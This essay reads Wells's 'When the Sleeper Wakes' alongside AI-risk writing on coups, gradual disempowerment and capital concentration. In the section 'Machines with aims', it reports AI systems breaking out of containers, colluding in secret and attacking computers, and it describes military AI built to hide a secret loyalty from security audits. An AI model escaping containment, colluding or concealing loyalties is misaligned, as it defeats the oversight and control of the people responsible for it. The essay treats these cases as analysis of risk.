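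Ostrog isn't worried about the rebels because he thinks they have no leader or capable organiser. But when he sends for troops from Africa, his niece, who is inside the government, tells the crowd about it. When he seizes Graham in the Council House, builders repairing a hole in the wall see the struggle and call for help. Ostrog controls the aircraft and the power supply, but he can't govern without people near him, and some of them side with the rebels. He escapes only because a pilot is still willing to fetch him from the roof.

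### The African police

Ostrog uses African troops to guard against desertion. He thinks they are loyal because they have no political ideas, and he says the Council might have survived if it had used them in London. They also have no friends or relatives among the strikers, which is a sound reason for a ruler to want them, but Wells explains their behaviour mainly by race.

*‘Savage times come again’* connects the novel with two campaigns by the journalist E. D. Morel. He first exposed the abuses of the Congo Free State, where King Leopold II's African soldiers, under European officers, forced people to gather rubber. After the First World War, he attacked France in openly racist terms for stationing African troops in Germany. In both campaigns, Morel condemned imperial violence but presented African soldiers as the most frightening part of it, and the article finds the same mixture in Wells.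 In the 1899 text, Graham wonders whether the coming attack is a kind of atonement, since white people have ruled Africans by force for two hundred years. This passage is the novel's plainest admission that Europeans were to blame, and Wells cut it in 1910.

Critics disagree about the purpose of the novel's racism. Patrick Parrinder suggests that Wells gives racist opinions to his leaders in order to criticise them. John Huntington sees the racism as a way to avoid real political analysis. Against the more charitable reading, the article argues that the novel gives no reason to doubt the reports of atrocities in Paris. This goes slightly too far, because some of those reports come from the same machine that wrongly announces that Graham is asleep. The article has better evidence in the scene just before Graham attacks the aeroplanes, where the narrator leaves Graham's point of view to look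 inside one of them and describes the soldiers with open contempt, in the narrator's own voice rather than a character's.

Huntington's criticism also fits the plot. Wells shows how a ruler can buy an aeronaut's loyalty, frighten a policeman or lose his niece's support, but he never asks why the African police obey. The history in the article suggests some reasons. Leopold's officers forced some men to serve, and one recruit told the British consul Roger Casement that he had joined "to be with the hunters rather than the hunted". Some garrisons mutinied, but the historian David Killingray, quoted in the article, thinks arming colonial subjects was usually less risky than it sounds, because local divisions kept supplying willing recruits. Ostrog's plan is therefore plausible, but the troops' loyalty would depend on their circumstances, and he could lose it as the Council lost the loyalty of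 its police.

### Could a pleasure-seeking class last?

George Orwell thought Wells had made the rulers too soft. He discussed the novel in "Prophecies of Fascism", a review of four reprinted books about the future, which The Spectator's *How America influenced George Orwell* dates to July 1940, shortly after the fall of France. He saw Wells's upper class as cynics who lived for pleasure and believed in nothing, and he thought Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* exaggerated the same idea. In a passage that Raphael quotes in *What do you make of Orwell's take on "Brave New World"?*, a 2023 online discussion, Orwell argued that no such society could last "more than a couple of generations", because rulers need a strict morality and an almost religious belief in themselves. He preferred Jack London's *The Iron Heel*, whose plutocrats hold power for seven centuries because they sincerely believe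 civilisation depends on them.

One reply in that discussion objects that Orwell mistook who rules in Huxley's book, since the World Controllers at the top are not idlers. Wells's Ostrog is no idler either. He works constantly and believes in the Over-man with something like religious conviction. He also shares Orwell's view of hedonists. When Graham protests that the people he met at the reception are no aristocracy, Ostrog answers "Oh! not those!" and says that most of them will die out in the Pleasure Cities.

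Ostrog is too quick to dismiss his guests, though. Nearly all of them are powerful officials or their close relations, and they run the food supply, the schools and the air. They have also come through a revolution comfortably. The Poet Laureate, a cousin of one of the fallen Councillors, is at the party only about a day after the Council's defeat. A class like this could probably last a long time, as long as it changes sides promptly and somebody else does the hard work of ruling. The people at the top have less room for error. The Council ruled openly for only about fifty years before it fell, close to Orwell's couple of generations.

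## Who cites the novel on AI, and how far the comparison holds

Writers on AI rarely cite *When the Sleeper Wakes*. The clearest citation is part of one sentence in *Radium Age AI* (Glenn, 2022), a survey of thinking machines in early science fiction. Joshua Glenn says that E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) was a response to the novel and to Wells's *A Modern Utopia*. He does not use the novel as a warning about wealth or power. He also describes its people as "contented Londoners" in an underground society. This description fits the novel poorly, because Wells's London towers above the ground and its workers revolt twice in about a week.

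Hidden Frequencies' *H. G. Wells’s World Brain and the Plight of the Invisible Worker* uses the novel only as decoration, opening with one of its original illustrations, "Graham's Escape". The essay is about *World Brain*, Wells's 1930s proposal for a worldwide store of knowledge. Pandaemonium's *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology* (2024), an essay on fears about AI, begins with a different Wells novel, *The World Set Free*, in which an atomic war leads to a world government.

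The historian Jill Lepore comes closer to the subject of the Sleeper's story. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026), she argues that a few corporations are replacing elected government with automated systems. The second half of her book draws on science fiction, according to a review in Business Standard (2026), and she accuses Silicon Valley's billionaires of "reading cautionary tales as instruction manuals". She told Kane, in *Jill Lepore on why Silicon Valley gets science fiction wrong*, that her favourite of these tales is "The Machine Stops". She does mention Wells in Hedges (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, but as an important socialist and anti-imperialist, a description that this novel would complicate.

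Forster's story is an odd match for Lepore's argument. She describes the artificial state as government by "machines owned by corporations, owned by people who we did not elect". Forster's Machine supplies everything to people who live alone in cells, until it breaks down and they die. Nobody seems to own it, and Glenn finds it unclear who programs it. Wells's Council of trustees fits Lepore's description much better.

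Other essays from 2026 make different comparisons. *Elon’s Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong* (Ferguson, 2026) discusses Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a society run by artificial minds. *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Finn, 2026) mentions the films *Her* and *The Terminator*. Joel Kotkin's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (spiked, 2026) compares the owners of technology companies to the barons who confronted King John. Asano's history of England begins near the same point, with landowners taking power from the monarchy.

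The AI arguments that most resemble Wells's reasoning are in work on coups, institutions and economics. The comparison with Wells does not appear in that work.

### Staff who cannot desert

The Council fell because its pilots, police and workers changed sides. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could protect rulers from this kind of desertion. Until now, anyone seizing a country has needed soldiers to obey orders and officials to keep the government running, and enough refusals could stop the attempt. If AI systems can do these jobs, a leader could replace those people with systems loyal only to him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a dictator who already holds power. He could build a completely loyal army and police force of drones and robots to put down any uprising.

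The hypnotists in the novel can give a worker a skill but not a desire, so someone else could still bribe any pilot they train. AI developers, by contrast, try to shape both a system's abilities and how it uses them. If they learn to do this reliably, a ruler could have AI pilots that never change sides.

Davidson and colleagues also describe something close to Ostrog's bargain with the Master Aeronaut. The people who build military AI could make it secretly loyal to themselves. The AI would pass the army's security tests, and its builders could use it for a coup once the army depended on it. The proposed remedies include auditing systems for hidden loyalties and buying AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. The second might have saved the Council, which had put its whole air service under one officer.

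Hacking creates a similar weakness. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a cyber-attack can put an enemy's forces under the attacker's control as well as disable them. A robot police force might be safe from the gradual loss of loyalty that Ostrog suffers, but still change sides all at once if it were hacked.

*AI-Enabled Coups* also warns that a few people might have sole access to the most capable systems and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or persuade the public. The Council did something similar when it withheld the flying machine. It had to do so for about a century, but if AI advances quickly enough, a lead of a few years might have the same effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a company or country with a temporary lead in AI could make its dominance permanent, for example by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or by shaping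 regulation.

For the moment, the owners of AI companies still need people. Kotkin cites a former head of the Bay Area Council, a business group, who says technology executives go along with their staff's politics because they "fear their employees". Hidden Frequencies describes a much larger workforce that labels data, checks AI outputs and performs household tasks so that machines can learn them. These workers are in a weaker position than Wells's labourers, who share a uniform and gather in the same halls, because they work out of sight and often without contact with one another. But Finn calls Lepore's artificial state "incredibly brittle" because it depends on so many willing people.

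*AI-Enabled Coups* is about AI that is more capable than this, though it is hard to say how much more. Even Ostrog's niece and a few builders helped bring him down, so a ruler who wanted complete safety would have to replace almost everyone near him with AI. A less ambitious ruler could start with the people whose refusal matters most. If the Council had been able to automate only its aircraft, Ostrog would have had to fight for control of the air instead of buying it.

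### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose power without a coup. People influence institutions openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because institutions cannot work without them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers, so both have reasons to keep people fairly healthy, educated and content. These reasons weaken as AI takes over more of the work. Each replacement may be sensible by itself, and a company or country that refuses to make it may lose to a competitor that does. Money can then buy political influence, and political decisions can speed up further replacement. The paper argues that the loss of influence could become irreversible.

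*Gradual Disempowerment* describes an outcome that would look rather like the novel's England in 2100, which still has a king and elections although power has moved elsewhere. But Asano's image of a grub in a seed implies that some group is taking power from the old institution. In the paper's scenario, people could lose control without anybody intending to take it, and the owners of the AI systems could eventually lose it too.

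Lepore told Hedges that government by machine came about largely by accident during the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, but that a small number of men now want to replace democratic states with their own rule. Similarly, the trustees in Wells's novel come to use party organisations that nobody created for them.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho considers a related "tail risk", an unlikely but very damaging outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic and egalitarian institutions. He thinks AI could differ from earlier automation because it takes over mental work, spreads easily across the world, has uses almost everywhere and matters to national security. He also thinks AI could bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

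*Gradual Disempowerment* extends Ostrog's theory that common people lose power once rulers stop needing them as soldiers. Britain and the United States have stayed democratic without conscription, but both governments still need their citizens to work and pay taxes. If AI removed those needs too, that record would be much less reassuring.

One objection is that ordinary people would have AI too. If the systems served their users faithfully, voters could ask them which policies threatened their interests and how to organise against them. This is a serious objection, and the workers in Wells's London have no such help, only the Babble Machines. But the objection depends on ordinary users getting honest advice from systems that somebody else owns, and acting on it while their votes and work still count.

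### Capital that no longer needs labour

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth keeps concentrating unless something interrupts it. They think he was wrong about the past because machines have needed workers. As owners built more machines, workers became relatively scarce, so wages rose and each additional machine earned less. This slowed the growth of large fortunes. If AI and robots can do all the work, additional machines no longer raise wages, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the capital. The people who save the most or find the best investments then grow steadily richer relative to everyone else.

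Wars and spendthrift heirs have also broken up fortunes. Trammell and Patel suggest that AI might make both less common, by stabilising the world and by giving the dead more control over how their heirs use the money. Warming achieved that kind of control by leaving his company to a man in a trance. As a remedy, Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive tax on capital. It would have to be worldwide, or nearly so, because owners who need no local workers can easily move their capital elsewhere.

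The blog No Set Gauge reached a different conclusion, which Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises and then responds to. It argues that once AI does all the work, people can no longer rise by getting a good job or founding a business. Everyone has roughly equally good AI investment advice, so everyone earns the same return. The economy may grow spectacularly, but each person's share of it stays the same as it was when AI took over the work.

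No Set Gauge puts the excess return at zero for every owner, while Trammell and Patel expect it to be positive for the largest savers. Trammell and Patel are more convincing on this point. Equal returns would keep people's shares of wealth fixed only if everyone also spent the same proportion of their wealth, and poor people have to spend most of their income. Fixed shares would also be a poor model of the Council, because today's rich would stay rich but none of them would come to own the world.

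In an interview that Ferguson quotes, Elon Musk predicts that robots and AI will produce more than anyone could consume, making money unnecessary and work as optional as gardening. Ferguson thinks such limitless abundance is very unlikely. Even if Musk is right about production, somebody would still decide who receives the goods. Everyone might then depend on that person's terms, as the destitute in the novel depend on the Labour Company's.

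The Company needs their work, though, so a strike is a serious problem for Ostrog. If robots ran the factories, a strike would not hurt him. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten notes that after such a change everyone's income would depend entirely on politics and law. The poor would be safer from forced labour than Wells's workers are, since nobody would want their labour, but they would have lost the main thing they could withhold.

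### Owning without controlling

Graham's legal title gives him no control over the people who hold him prisoner. In *On Owning Galaxies* (2026), the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen raises a similar problem with the idea that shares in AI companies might one day entitle people to moons or galaxies. Property rights depend on somebody enforcing them, and a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would have no need to honour a list of shareholders. If it did not care about people, their claims would be worthless. Even if it did, what people received would depend on its values or on whoever directed it, and there is little reason to expect either to follow the shareholdings.

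One possible reply is that the people who build a superintelligence could instruct it to uphold existing property law. Rivals who might otherwise fight over the future could find it easy to agree on the present list of owners because it already exists.

The novel gives some support to both sides. Graham's guards all obey the trustees, but the trustees cannot simply abolish his ownership, because they claim to govern on his behalf. Ostrog wants Graham for the same reason, and the crowds will fight for "the Sleeper" before they know anything about him. Graham's title doesn't enable him to give orders, but it is very useful for rallying people behind a cause. This only works while rulers need to justify their rule and need popular support, and a superintelligence with its own robots might need neither.

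Wells later wrote, in the text reprinted as Baen's *Preface from the 1921 edition* (1921), that the Sleeper "is of course the average man, who owns everything" and neglects it, though he need only "choose to take hold of his possessions". Read this way, Graham resembles the citizens in *Gradual Disempowerment*, whose institutions still formally belong to them, more than a shareholder with a claim on a galaxy. But the preface makes the remedy sound easier than the story does, since Graham decides to take hold of his possessions and, at the end of the revised version, nobody knows whether he has succeeded.

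### Machines with aims, and much less time

The machines in Wells have no aims of their own. A Babble Machine broadcasts lies because its owner wants them told, and an aeroplane goes where its pilot steers it, so the question is always which people control the equipment. AI could also be under nobody's control. Hedges describes an incident in July 2026 in which more than 1,000 AI systems broke out of their containers, colluded in secret and attacked other computers, pursuing their own goals instead of the ones OpenAI had assigned them. The company discovered and contained them.

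This makes a perfectly loyal robot army less certain. If developers cannot reliably control an AI system's goals, a dictator who replaces his police with such systems has exchanged one risk of disobedience for another. He might prefer the new risk, since robots have no family ties to the strikers. The danger to everyone else is not necessarily smaller. In the novel, power lost by one group of humans always passes to another, but AI systems that disobey a tyrant need not side with the people he oppresses.

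Wells's process is also very slow, because the Council spends much of its first 150 years multiplying a small share of the world's wealth. Someone who started with a hundredth of that wealth would need to increase their share only fiftyfold to own half. At the excess return Graham's savings would have needed, 7.6% a year, this would take about fifty years instead of 203. A coup with AI could happen much faster, because it would not require buying the world first.

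A rapid seizure of power would be easier to notice than the trustees' gradual one, though it would leave less time to respond. The trustees hid behind hundreds of company names for decades, and people grew used to each change before the next one came. An AI-based tyranny might also last longer than the Council's. Software does not age, and its owners can copy it exactly, so a regime that ran on it might never decline as the Council did when weaker trustees replaced its founders.

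In 1921 Wells reassured himself that anyone able enough to enslave the world would have too fine a character to do it. Many AI researchers would reject this as a general rule about intelligence because of the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named. The thesis holds that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could pursue almost any final goal.

Wells was talking about people, and he could be right about them even if the orthogonality thesis is true. Able humans might tend to be kind because of how they grow up and whom they depend on, and an AI system need not share that history. The thesis concerns what is possible, not what a particular system will want, which developers can try to influence. Finn mentions that Anthropic has begun training some models on stories in which AI assistants give sound advice in ethically ambiguous situations. If the thesis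 is right, such training has to supply the good character that Wells expected to come with ability.
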